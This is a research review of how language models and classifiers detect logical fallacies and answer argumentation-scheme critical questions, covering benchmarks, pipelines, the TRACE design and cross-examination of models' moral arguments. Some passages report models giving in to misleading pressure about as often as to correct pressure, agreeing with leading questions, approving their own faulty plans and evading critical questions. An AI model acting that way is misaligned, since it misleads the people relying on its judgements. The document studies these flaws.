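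The labels in this test fit the theory poorly. Of the Touché arguments that the classifier flagged, only 15% got the label of the fallacy they resembled. Picking one of the eight fallacies at random would have been right about 12.5% of the time. Either many of these arguments resemble a fallacy only loosely, without sharing its scheme, or recognising the scheme explains few of the false positives on these comments.

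Touché's data also shows that tidier prose isn't the main reason for the high rate on Gemini's arguments. The classifier flagged 24.6% of the original Reddit comments and 26.2% of the base texts. It flagged 36.6% of the enhanced texts, although these were meant to express the same sound arguments.

None of these figures is the rate a detector would have in ordinary use, as Singh and colleagues say of their generated arguments. How often a detector meets scheme-matched arguments matters a lot to anyone running one, though Singh and colleagues consider it beside the point. If the classifier flagged 59% of scheme-matched arguments and 15% of other sound ones, it would flag about 16% of all sound arguments if 3% of them were scheme-matched, and 37% if half were. A chatbot that often cites experts or reasons from samples could be closer to the second case, but the study includes no count for chatbot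 answers.

### Large language models and the wording of the prompt

Three large language models took the same test in August 2026, with no special training on the benchmarks. The prompt listed the eight fallacies and "none", and the models had to answer with only a label.

| Detector | CoCoLoFa's own sound comments flagged | Scheme-matched arguments flagged | Original label: scheme-matched minus controls |
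|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained | 16.6% | 58.9% | 40.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 points |

All three models gave the original fallacy's label to scheme-matched arguments far more often than to controls, so the pattern isn't just a result of training on CoCoLoFa. They also gave controls the label matching the controls' own scheme much more often than the original fallacy's label. But each Claude model flagged scheme-matched arguments only about 13 points more often than CoCoLoFa's ordinary sound comments. Qwen flagged them no more often, so its false-positive rates alone show no particular problem with scheme-matched arguments.

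Singh and colleagues suggest that the effect gets weaker as models become more capable. Sonnet, which they describe as the most capable model in the test, had smaller differences than Haiku, but Qwen had the smallest of all. Three models are too few to establish a trend.

When the researchers then asked whether the argument commits a logical fallacy, yes or no, the gap reversed for both Claude models. Sonnet now flagged scheme-matched arguments 7.7 points less often than CoCoLoFa's own sound comments, and Haiku 33.2 points less often. Qwen also flagged them less often, by 25.6 points.

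One likely reason is that an ordinary comment may have a weakness that isn't on the list of eight. A model that has to choose from the list will often answer "none", while a model answering yes or no can flag any weakness it detects. Gemini had instructions to state good grounds, so its arguments may have had fewer weaknesses. If so, the language models can recognise some of what makes an argument good, and a list of fallacy names makes them focus more on the argument's pattern, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't name a fallacy, so comparing labels can't show whether the models still relied on schemes.

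It would be a mistake to conclude that yes-or-no questions are safer. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, an earlier study by the first author alone, tested two Llama models on 150 sound and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the sound ones contained phrases like "experts say" or "therefore", which might mislead a detector. The prompts led to very different false-positive rates:

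| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 9% | 19% |
| Four worked examples | 21% | 34% |
| Plain yes-or-no question | 54% | 74% |

Both models caught at least 98% of the fallacies with every prompt, so the detailed instructions prevented most of the false alarms with little or no loss in detection. The detailed prompt also allowed only two answers, "valid" or "fallacy", so the number of options can't explain the improvement. The larger model did worse with all three prompts. The false-positive rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt should measure it again.

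Singh and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in all three models they tested, so their results don't show how models perform when they reason at length before answering. Earlier evidence is mixed. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o's false positives on CoCoLoFa, but reasoning models tended to do worse in the test by Xu and colleagues. Longer reasoning could lead a model to check whether the oceanographer is qualified, or to produce more objections to her.

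### Can training fix it?

The study by Singh alone also tried a remedy. GPT-4 wrote 703 pairs of arguments, each with a sound argument and a fallacious one that was as similar as possible. In one pair, the sound argument says that a plant died because it had no sunlight for two weeks. The fallacious one says that the plant died shortly after someone played rock music, so the music must have killed it. Singh trained one classifier on CoCoLoFa alone and another on CoCoLoFa plus these pairs, then ran both on the 300 mostly Reddit arguments:

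| Training data | Sound arguments flagged | Fallacies caught | F1 on CoCoLoFa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa | 64% | 84% | 0.862 |
| CoCoLoFa and the pairs | 27% | 95% | 0.866 |

With the extra training, the detector produced less than half as many false positives and caught more fallacies. Its score on CoCoLoFa's own test barely changed, which supports the complaint that this score can hide a serious weakness. However, the size of the improvement is uncertain because Singh trained each version only once and created both the method and the test.

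The better classifier still made some familiar mistakes, such as labelling fair criticisms of a source's funding as personal attacks and flagging well-supported slippery slope arguments. It might therefore flag the woman's objection that a rival manufacturer pays Pettifer.

Singh and colleagues did not train a detector on Scheme Foils, so it is unknown whether that would help. A classifier could learn the phrases that Gemini uses to signal good grounds, much as word-counting programs learned the clues in Touché's enhanced text. Testing such a detector would require scheme-matched arguments from people or from a different model.

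## Turning answers to critical questions into a verdict

A fallacy detector that flags a good appeal to an expert has not checked whether the expert is qualified. A program that answers critical questions does check this, but it must then turn its answers into a verdict, and it can make a mistake at any stage.

### One argument, two procedures

Suppose someone argues that it is reasonable to require a background check and training for gun ownership, because driving a car requires a licence and owning a gun is similar. If a detector with a fallacy checklist flags this argument, it will probably label it "false analogy". The author can learn from this label that the comparison is bad, but not which difference between cars and guns matters.

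A judge using schemes identifies an argument from analogy and asks its three critical questions. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025), in *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, use this argument as their example and answer the questions like this:

| Critical question | Answer | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Do differences between the two cases undermine the similarity? | Yes | Bad |
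| Is the claim true in the first case, driving? | Yes | Good |
| Is there another case like driving where the claim is false? | No | Good |

The argument fails the first question. The only explanation given is that driving a car differs significantly from owning a gun, which is hardly more informative than the label. A better explanation would give a specific difference, such as that the licence is for driving a car but the conclusion is about owning a gun. The author could then repair the argument by explaining why ownership alone creates enough danger, or by limiting the conclusion to people who carry guns in public. She could also reply that the difference doesn't matter, and her critic would at least know what they disagreed about.

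A language model can explain a fallacy label too, but a checklist doesn't require it to look for anything in the argument's favour. The answers to the scheme's questions also record what the argument gets right. Answering them takes more work, since the judge has to make four decisions about this argument instead of one.

### A pipeline that answers the questions

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence's pipeline automates the scheme method. One model identifies the argument's scheme, the program looks up that scheme's critical questions, and a second model answers each one yes or no. If the argument fails any question, the pipeline labels it potential misinformation and gives the failed question as the explanation. That label is harsh for the gun argument, because a relevant difference between two cases may only weaken an analogy.

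To train and test the models, they built a corpus of 3,566 arguments. They used an OpenAI model to generate 4,000, one for each combination of 20 schemes, 100 topics and two sides, and five experts discarded those that didn't fit the scheme, the topic or the side. The experts then gave 4,687 answers to the critical questions for 1,794 of the arguments, covering ten schemes. They answered "yes", "possibly yes", "I'm not sure", "possibly no" or "no", and supplied evidence for their answers.

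Some of Walton's questions needed rewording to fit a yes-or-no answer. For example, "What actions or other indications show that a large majority accepts A?" became a question about whether there are any such indications. Yes-or-no answers are easy to score but lose information. A program that checks only whether Pettifer said that rovazole makes pelandin build up dangerously can show that she didn't, but not that she said the drugs might interact.

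When two experts answered the same questions, their Cohen's kappa was 0.42, counting "possibly yes" as "yes" and "possibly no" as "no". That is only moderate agreement, so no model could match every expert. Linguists agreed less when they decided whether comments were free of fallacies, with a kappa of 0.28 for CoCoLoFa and 0.14 for the Reddit collection. People may find it easier to agree on specific questions than on whether an argument is fallacious, but the texts and tasks differed too much for a firm conclusion.

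### What each stage scored

The arguments in the corpus are textbook-like, because the OpenAI model wrote them from templates that set out each scheme's premises and conclusion. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence therefore also tested their scheme classifier, based on RoBERTa, on 100 arguments from broadcast debates:

| Arguments | Categories | Extra training on debates | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook-like | 20 schemes | No | 0.99 |
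| Broadcast debate | 20 schemes | No | 0.01 |
| Broadcast debate | 20 schemes | Yes | 0.02 |
| Broadcast debate | 8 groups of schemes | No | 0.32 |
| Broadcast debate | 8 groups of schemes | Yes | 0.45 |

The classifier went from nearly perfect to failing almost completely on debates, because speakers rarely state every premise. The textbook version of an argument from waste includes the premise that stopping now would throw away earlier efforts. But in one debate, the speaker argued only that we need to embed the successes we have had and that there is still work to do.

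Combining the schemes into eight groups helped. The schemes in each group have similar critical questions, so finding the right group may still be enough to choose roughly the right questions. But the extra training used only 187 debate arguments, and even the best score was less than half the score on textbook-like arguments.

The question-answering stage had an easier test. It used only textbook-like arguments and gave each model the correct questions, so mistakes about the scheme couldn't affect the results. The macro F1 scores were:

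| Model | Argument and question only | With the experts' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the corpus | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.29 | 0.35 |

RoBERTa got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, both when the correct answer was yes and when it was no. GPT-4's mistakes were more one-sided: it wrongly answered yes to 53% of the questions whose correct answer was no. For most critical questions, "no" indicates a fault in the argument, so a pipeline using GPT-4 would miss many faults.

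The opposite happened with checklists, where GPT-4o flagged about half of CoCoLoFa's sound comments. One possible explanation is that these models tend to agree with whatever the question suggests, whether a fallacy or a reliable source. Asking each critical question a second time with the wording reversed would test this.

Errors also clustered on particular questions. RoBERTa, the best model in the study, was wrong more often than right on two of the three questions about analogies. One of these is the question that the study's own example, the gun argument, fails. The test set had only 462 questions spread over ten schemes, so the results for any single question are rough.

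Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence scored the two stages separately. They report no accuracy for the final verdict and no comparison with a classifier that labels fallacies directly. GPT-4 and Mixtral are old models, and the best models of late 2026 would probably answer more of the questions correctly.

### How errors add up

Suppose a program identifies the scheme correctly 80% of the time and answers each of five critical questions correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that it gets everything right is

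0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.47.

With the 65% accuracy Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved at identifying schemes in the Kialo comments, the figure would be 38%. Real errors probably aren't independent, since a program that misreads an argument may answer several questions wrongly. If the five answers were always right or wrong together, the program would get everything right 72% of the time.

A program can also reach the right verdict after making a mistake. If an argument relies on an unqualified expert and the program wrongly classifies her as dishonest, it will still flag the argument. So the probability of answering every question correctly is a poor estimate of how often the verdict is right, and the two kinds of wrong verdict need separate calculations.

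Suppose the program has identified the scheme correctly, every question about a sound argument has a good answer, and a fallacious argument fails exactly one question. The results then depend on how many bad answers the program requires before flagging an argument:

| Accuracy of answers | Bad answers required | Sound arguments flagged | Fallacies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five questions, 90% each | One | 41% | 93% |
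| Five questions, 90% each | Two | 8% | 31% |
| Three questions, 75% each | One | 58% | 86% |
| Three questions, 75% each | Two | 16% | 34% |

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence's rule flags an argument after a single bad answer. With five questions, there are five chances to flag a sound argument by mistake, and 41% of sound arguments are flagged. The result for three questions is close to RoBERTa's on the corpus, where arguments had between two and three questions on average. So a pipeline that uses the right questions can still flag as many sound arguments as the detectors it was meant to improve on.

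Requiring two bad answers prevents most of the false alarms but misses most of the fallacies, because one serious fault can ruin an argument. If Pettifer designs tablet coatings, good answers to the questions about her honesty and her data won't make her an expert on drug interactions.

The pipeline does have an advantage when a person reviews its flags. If the reviewer is told that an argument failed because the expert works in another field, they can look up the expert's field and quickly dismiss a false alarm. Given only the label "appeal to authority", they would have to work out what to check. But the explanation can mislead, because a program that answers each of five questions with 90% accuracy would identify the one real fault and no imaginary ones in only 59% of fallacious arguments.

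### Questions that need outside facts

The argument itself rarely shows whether Pettifer is an expert, whether she said what the chatbot attributes to her or whether other pharmacologists agree. A program that has only the text must rely on information already in its model, which can't contain much about an obscure pharmacologist.

The human experts found the evidence used in the experiments, so the pipeline did not have to search for it. That evidence raised RoBERTa's score only from 0.71 to 0.74 and made no significant difference to GPT-4's. A complete system would need another stage to find the evidence, and that stage would make its own errors.

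Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence think that two of the questions about analogies, and one about popular practice, had poor results because they depend on good outside information. They describe two other difficult questions, from the argument from example and argument from waste schemes, as highly subjective. A better search engine should help with a question about what most people do, but it won't settle a question on which reasonable people differ.

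A yes-or-no answer also can't show that evidence is missing. The human experts could say they weren't sure, but the models couldn't. The Carneades model handles missing evidence by distinguishing exceptions, such as Pettifer being dishonest, from assumptions, such as her having data to support her claim. The argument still stands if nobody has found any evidence about her honesty, but it fails if someone asks for her data and nobody can find any. A pipeline could apply the same distinction if its models could also answer "unknown".

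### Prompts that add context to fallacy labels

Other researchers have kept the fallacy labels and tried to make detectors consider more than an argument's wording. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, do this with prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. A model writes a counterargument to the text, an explanation of its reasoning and a statement of its goal.
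2. The model turns each of these into a question about the text.
3. The detector classifies the text once with each question, and the program records how confident it was each time.
4. The detector classifies the text again, with all three questions in the prompt, ranked by that confidence.

In one of their examples, somebody asks whether television is good for children's minds, and another person tells them to find a job instead of watching it. Without any of the three questions, GPT-4 labelled the reply a red herring (a change of subject), but the correct label was *ad hominem*. With any one of the questions, it gave the correct label. The question based on the explanation asked whether "the speaker's personal attack" was a distraction, so the model had practically identified the fallacy while writing the question.

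The gains varied enormously between the five collections of fallacies. These are GPT-4's macro F1 scores for naming the fallacy:

| Collection | GPT-4 alone | With the ranked questions |
|---|---|---|
| News propaganda | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Argotario | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Educational examples | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Covid-19 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Climate change | 0.11 | 0.71 |

The large gain on Covid-19 is weak evidence because the test set may have had only 14 texts. That size fits all the accuracy figures for the collection, with GPT-4 getting 5 texts right on its own and 12 with the questions. The gain on climate change is sensitive to how the questions are ranked. When GPT-4 received the same three questions in a random ranking, its score fell from 0.71 to 0.25, and with no ranking it fell to 0.59.

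Counterarguments, the closest of the three to critical questions, helped least, and explanations helped most. All three could mislead the detector. GPT-4 correctly labelled as *ad hominem* a remark about not lending money to someone who looks unemployed, but changed its answer to faulty generalisation when given any of the questions.

Jeong and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, although four of the five collections include texts without fallacies. Macro F1 can rise because the detector classifies fallacies more accurately, even if it also flags sound arguments more often. This is somewhat worrying because several of the generated questions are worded as if the text were faulty, such as "What is the flaw in the argument presented in this statement?" That question leaves no room for an answer in the argument's favor, unlike a critical question such as "Is the source an expert in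 this field?"

### Training on near-identical pairs

The evidence on this point is better for Singh's training on pairs of similar arguments, which more than halved a classifier's false-positive rate. Each pair works a bit like a critical question that someone has already answered. In one pair, a plant's death is attributed to a lack of sunlight in one argument and to rock music in the other. Only the first cause is plausible, so the classifier has to learn something other than the causal pattern the arguments share.

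The same kind of training has backfired in detecting sexism and hate speech, where developers also want to avoid flagging innocent text. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) found that models trained on such pairs had higher false-positive rates than models trained without them. The study suggests that the models trained on pairs relied on the features that define hate speech and ignored the surrounding context. A fallacy classifier could make a similar mistake if it learned to treat any mention of a source's funding as a personal attack.

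Singh built the pairs without using argumentation schemes. A developer could instead write pairs for each scheme in which one argument answers a particular critical question well and the other answers it badly. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether giving every scheme an equal share of the sound examples would reduce false positives. They also point out that the 2025 pipeline needs annotated data and two models. Their own proposal corrects the set of sound examples without changing the detector's design, but they leave showing that this improves detection for later work.

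### TRACE and the music lessons

*TRACE*, published in July 2026, proposes a structured record that an AI agent would have to write before saving a memory or acting on a plan. The record includes the claim, the type of argument, the answers to its critical questions, a verdict and a suggested repair. The possible verdicts are accept, qualify, revise, defer and reject, so an argument that lacks evidence doesn't have to be judged simply good or bad.

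Its main example is the argument that students who take music lessons do better in maths tests, so schools should fund music programmes to raise maths scores. The procedure splits this into three claims:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Students who take music lessons score higher | Accept provisionally | The data need to confirm the difference |
| Funding lessons would raise scores | Defer | Family income or parental involvement could explain the difference |
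| Schools should therefore fund lessons | Reject as stated | It rests on the unsupported causal claim and ignores alternatives such as tutoring |

The verdict on the second claim includes a list of evidence that could settle it, such as an experiment that randomly assigns students to lessons. The suggested repair is to defend music programmes for their musical benefits and drop the promise about maths. A detector might label the whole argument "false cause". That would be a fair criticism of the second claim, but it wouldn't separate that claim from the first, which may well be true.

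*TRACE* applies a formal test to critical questions that have a counterpart in statistics or logic, such as whether a third factor could explain a correlation. Suppose 60 of every 100 well-off students and 20 of every 100 other students get high maths scores, whether or not they take music lessons. If 80 of 100 well-off students take lessons and only 20 of 100 others do, then 52% of the students with lessons score high, compared with 28% of those without. That is a difference of 24 percentage points, even though the lessons have no effect.

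In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the data give P(high score | lessons), the share of students with lessons who score high. The policy depends on P(high score | do(lessons)), the share who would score high if the school gave everyone lessons. Once someone has listed the possible causes, a formal test can determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the second quantity. If they aren't, the correct verdict is to defer or give a range.

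So far *TRACE* is only a design, with no claims about its performance. The paper specifies results that would count against it. For example, the eight-stage procedure would be unjustified if a single model call could fill in an equally good record at a similar cost. The paper also states that the automatic checks test whether a record is consistent, not whether it is true. A model that invented a study by Pettifer could write a record that passed all of them.

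### Is it fair to count answers?

*TRACE* measures critical-question coverage, the number of questions answered divided by the number that apply. It then multiplies coverage by a score for identifying the right scheme. If the scheme score is 0.65 and the record contains answers to four of the five questions that apply, the result is 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52.

In the music example, coverage is 60% even though the argument's causal claim has no adequate support. The argument raises five critical questions, and its author answered none of them. But three of the five, about third factors, reverse causation and whether the relation would hold in an experiment, have formal counterparts. *TRACE* counts such questions as answered once the formal test has dealt with them, even if the argument fails the test.

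This rule avoids penalizing the same fault twice, because the failure already counts against the argument under a separate measure for causal claims. But it means that coverage measures how thoroughly someone has examined an argument, not how well the argument did.

Counting only good answers wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose one appeal to Pettifer has good answers to five of the six questions, but the chatbot made up her statement. That appeal scores 83% even though it is worthless. Suppose another has good answers on her expertise, field, statement and evidence, but nobody has yet looked into her honesty or the views of other experts. It scores only 67%, yet it gives the woman a decent reason to avoid the combination until she learns more.

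The score also depends on the length of the list, even when the evidence for a claim is the same. Leaving one question unanswered lowers the score by 17 percentage points if the judge treats Pettifer's statement as an expert opinion, which has six questions, and by 50 points if the judge treats it as a sign, which has two.

*TRACE* avoids the worst of these problems because coverage doesn't determine the verdict. Faults such as unsupported premises and overstated conclusions can block acceptance however high the other scores are, and the rules forbid reporting a total score without listing these failures. Coverage is a reasonable way to check whether a judge has skipped part of the work, but a developer who used it to rank answers would reward chatbots for saying something about every question.

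### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have had the same model judge the same arguments once with a fallacy checklist and once with critical questions. Even the benchmark planned for *TRACE*, which would include a version without critical questions, has no fallacy checklist among its baselines.

The nearest experiment compares schemes with a simpler classification. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that rewrites an argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, including any unstated premises. One version sorts arguments into deduction, induction, analogy and abduction (inference to the best explanation). The other uses 60 of Walton's schemes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which version represented the original argument more faithfully, and the one with Walton's schemes won 46.5% of the comparisons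 that weren't ties.

So the longer catalogue did no better, and may have done slightly worse. But the experiment tested how well the system restated arguments, not whether it could tell good ones from bad. Ryu and colleagues also don't treat schemes and fallacies as competing methods. Their system looks for fallacies first, because a fallacy affects how it should restate the argument, and it can revise that judgement if the restatement keeps failing.

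Existing datasets provide parts of a direct test. Touché's 2026 competition covers fallacy detection and argument-type classification, but as separate tasks, and its argument types don't come with answers to critical questions. The 2025 corpus includes such answers but wasn't designed to compare fallacy labels. Scheme Foils includes sound arguments that resemble fallacies, but it checks only one critical question per argument.

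A fair test would give both methods the same model and the same access to a search engine. Otherwise, a scheme method that could look up Pettifer might win only because it had more information. The arguments would need to cite real sources, so that people could establish the correct answers in advance, and include both sound and fallacious uses of each scheme. The test should also include simply asking the model whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given. If that did as well as either method, neither the list of fallacies nor the list of questions would be contributing much.

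## Questioning a model about its own argument

Unlike a newspaper column, a language model can answer critical questions about its own argument. Its answers may show that it has good support for a conclusion it first defended badly. They may also be plausible reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached the conclusion.

### Eight questions before answering

An early method, *Critical-Questions-of-Thought* (Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons, 2024), had a language model question itself. Its questions were based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's six-part model of argument. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda (the data), so presumably (the qualifier) he is British (the claim). The step relies on the rule that people born in Bermuda are British (the warrant), and the nationality law of the time supports that rule (the backing). The conclusion fails if Harry has given up his nationality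 (the rebuttal).

Eight questions cover these parts, including whether evidence or accepted facts support the premises and whether the logical connections are valid. Another is whether the reasoning avoids fallacies, which reduces a fallacy checklist to one question. The same questions apply to any argument, so the model doesn't have to identify a scheme first. But general questions are worse than scheme-specific ones at finding particular faults.

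The procedure has four steps:

1. The model plans its answer as a series of premises and conclusions.
2. It answers the eight questions about its plan.
3. If at least seven answers are positive, it continues. Otherwise it starts again with a new plan. After five attempts, five positive answers are enough, and after ten it continues regardless.
4. It follows the plan to write its answer.

The researchers tried this with five models from 2024 on 40 reasoning and maths questions from a benchmark called MT-Bench. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10. The averages across the five models were:

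| Method | Reasoning | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.03 | 9.04 |
| Told to think step by step | 8.04 | 9.10 |
| With the eight questions | 8.40 | 9.55 |

Castagna and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 5%. That is a rise in scores, not in the share of correct answers, and it was measured on very few questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained an average of 0.35 points on reasoning, or seven points in total over 20 questions, which a single answer going from 2 to 9 would produce. GPT-4o was both one of the five models and the judge, and the researchers sometimes prompted it again, for instance when it had marked an answer down for being too long.

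Two of the models were also tested with the plan but without the questions. The plan alone raised the average score by about 0.23, and the questions added another 0.25. The questions seem to help, but the full procedure also let a model try up to ten plans, and the extra attempts may account for some of the second gain.

A model that questions its own argument can approve its own mistakes. Castagna and colleagues acknowledge that some faulty plans got through. In the 2025 pipeline study, GPT-4 tended to answer yes to critical questions, which suggests the same weakness. *TRACE* argues more generally that a model's checks on itself come from much the same learned associations as its first answer, so agreement between them may reflect those associations rather than the facts.

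Ryu and colleagues later trained models on arguments that their system had restated, and those models then did better on other critical-thinking tasks. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert instead used critical questions to test models that were already trained, usually with a different model asking the questions.

### A cross-examination in four phases

Henselmans and colleagues took 200 moral dilemmas from a survey written for language models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The survey has 680 scenarios in which neither of two actions is clearly better. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. These dilemmas have no answer key, so the test scores how well a model defends whatever verdict it reaches.

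As an invented example, suppose a friend has written a play that you found dull, and on opening night she asks whether you enjoyed it. In the first phase, a model gives its verdict, perhaps that you should say yes because kindness matters more than honesty that evening. The researchers keep both the reasoning that came before the verdict and the justification the model gives the reader, and they put each through the remaining phases separately.

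In the second phase, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the argument's scheme and adapts that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. The argument about the play uses value-based practical reasoning, which justifies an action by appealing to a goal and a value. The adapted questions might include whether you could be kind without lying and what would happen if your friend found out.

The model's answers to the questions then serve as its defence. The conversation still contains its justification but usually not its earlier reasoning, so the program pastes the reasoning back in when the questions are about it.

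In the last phase, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score the defence. They use three criteria for a good argument from the philosopher Trudy Govier, which closely match the general standard that Godden and Walton applied to expert opinion:

| Criterion | What it requires | A defence of the white lie that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | It is reasonable to believe the premises | "Nobody ever finds out about white lies." |
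| Relevance | The premises bear on the conclusion | "The theatre was full." |
| Good grounds | The premises together give enough reason for the conclusion | "She will be happy for an hour." |

Good grounds is the hardest criterion to meet. An argument can't have good grounds if its premises are irrelevant, and even acceptable, relevant premises may not be enough to support the conclusion.

The judges score each answer 0 on a criterion it doesn't meet, 0.5 on one it partly meets and 1 on one it fully meets. They then score the defence as a whole on the same criteria, except that the third becomes whether the model has dealt adequately with the questions. A defence fails if it gets the lowest mark on any of these. The judges also score how firmly the model kept to its position, but a low mark there doesn't count as a failure.

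### How the nine models did

Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would give 7,200 sets of marks. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, which removed 400, and refusals and technical faults removed 22 more. Of the remaining 6,778, 18.2% recorded a failure, but the rate varied enormously between models:

| Model | Defences that failed | Average score | Firmness of position | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
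|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.90 | Unknown |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.79 | 0.91 | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 0.86 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.75 | 0.91 | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large | 12.8% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.79 | 0.53 | 62.5% |

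A low failure rate is a modest achievement, because a partly met criterion counts as a pass. Most models averaged close to 0.5 on whether the defence as a whole had dealt with the questions. Even full marks wouldn't prove an argument good, since a list of critical questions can leave out something important.

Claude failed more than twelve times as often as DeepSeek, yet the two had the same average score. Almost all of Claude's failures were on good grounds or on dealing with the questions as a whole. Its claims scored higher for acceptability, averaging about 0.95 compared with 0.77 for DeepSeek's. Claude therefore ranks last by number of failures but ahead of three other models by average score.

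The judges' 89.6% agreement on whether a defence failed is good, but two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would still agree about 70% of the time. The actual judges disagreed on 29% of Claude's defences and 30% of Llama's, and these two models account for two thirds of all failures. Human review of those disagreements therefore had a large influence on both models' results.

Llama's result is also hard to interpret because Llama often left out the marker that the prompt told it to put at the start of its answer. The program then treated its whole first reply as reasoning, so the judges' scores partly reflect that mistake. Henselmans and colleagues expect that a new run without the marker would narrow the gap. Until someone does that run, the 50.6% is poor evidence of how well Llama argues.

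Claude was both a judge and one of the models being judged. In response to this concern, the team points out that GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences for not dealing with the questions as a whole about as often as Claude did. This is a good reason to think that Claude's low marks didn't come from judging itself. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, was also a judge, but the two models disagreed about whether a defence failed on only 0.5% of GPT-5.4's defences.

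These comparisons don't cover Claude's work in the second phase. The judges also scored each defence on all the criteria at once, so their overall impression could have affected every score. The team suggests scoring each criterion separately and using at least four judges from different model families.

### Concession or evasion?

Defences with poor grounds were almost as long as those with the best grounds (a median of 738 words, compared with 767), but they contained more hedging. In a 750-word defence, words such as "may", "might" and "could" appeared about ten times if the grounds were poor and about seven times otherwise. Expressions of doubt such as "I think" or "unclear" appeared in 27% of the defences with poor grounds and 19% of the rest.

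The criteria may explain part of this. "A white lie might spare her feelings" is easier to accept than "A white lie will spare her feelings", but it is a weaker reason to lie. So hedging should raise the marks for acceptability and lower those for good grounds, which fits Claude's results. The hedging may also be appropriate, because the researchers picked dilemmas in which neither action is clearly better. A model that sounds certain about them may be overconfident.

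Suppose a critical question raises the possibility that your friend might spend her savings on taking the play on tour. One model replies that in that case you should tell her the truth. This concession is warranted, because a presumptive argument should give way to a good objection. Another model replies that much could depend on the circumstances and that people have different values. This reply is evasive because it doesn't specify which circumstances would matter or why. The scoring can treat both replies as the same fault, since both weaken the original claim.

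Henselmans and colleagues admit that they can't tell from their scoring whether a model was right to narrow its claim. They searched the defences for phrases such as "you're right", but the search was inconclusive because 96.7% contained none. They still interpret the general pattern as evasion, arguing that the models could have given a conditional verdict at the start but usually added the conditions only after the questions. The late conditions are some evidence of evasion, but a good critical question should bring out conditions that the first answer missed.

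A judge found in only 2.1% of cases that a model had contradicted itself or abandoned its original argument. Henselmans and colleagues think the method can at least filter out defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises. That seems right, though the models may have had good reason to abandon some of their arguments.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models on moral questions with an answer key, pressing them sometimes towards the right answer and sometimes away from it. The models gave in to misleading pressure 37.1% of the time and to correct pressure 36.8% of the time. A prompt intended to make them more independent lowered these figures to 16.3% and 17.2%, so the models became firmer but no better at telling which pressure to resist. On a test that rewards firmness and has no answer key, this would probably look like an improvement.

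Henselmans and colleagues propose placing models in situations where the people affected by a decision can accept or reject a concession. This would give the judges more evidence. But people sometimes accept a concession because it suits them, so their acceptance wouldn't always show that the concession was warranted.

### Do the judges just prefer confidence?

Hedged defences might also score badly because the judges penalise hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they were correct. One judge, Llama 3 8B, accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers before the change but only 48% once they sounded uncertain. The larger Llama 3 70B's acceptance rate fell from 95% to 92%. Human judges went by correctness and weren't influenced by the added phrases.

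In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one sounded confident and the better one didn't. This reversed 35% of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts, but only 6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 10% of o4-mini's. The bias was much smaller in the stronger judges, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 may have little of it.

However, in both tests one answer was correct or better. When a dilemma has no agreed answer, a judge has less to go on apart from the wording, so a small preference for confidence could matter more. Henselmans and colleagues could check for this by removing the hedges from some low-scoring defences and having the judges score them again. If removing hedges that added nothing of substance raised the marks for good grounds a lot, the judges would be rewarding tone.

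### Reasoning and justification

All eight models whose reasoning could be scored defended that reasoning slightly better than the justification they wrote afterwards, even though a justification written for a reader might be expected to stand up better. The largest advantage for any model on the marks for individual answers was 0.032, about the effect of raising one mark in sixteen by a step.

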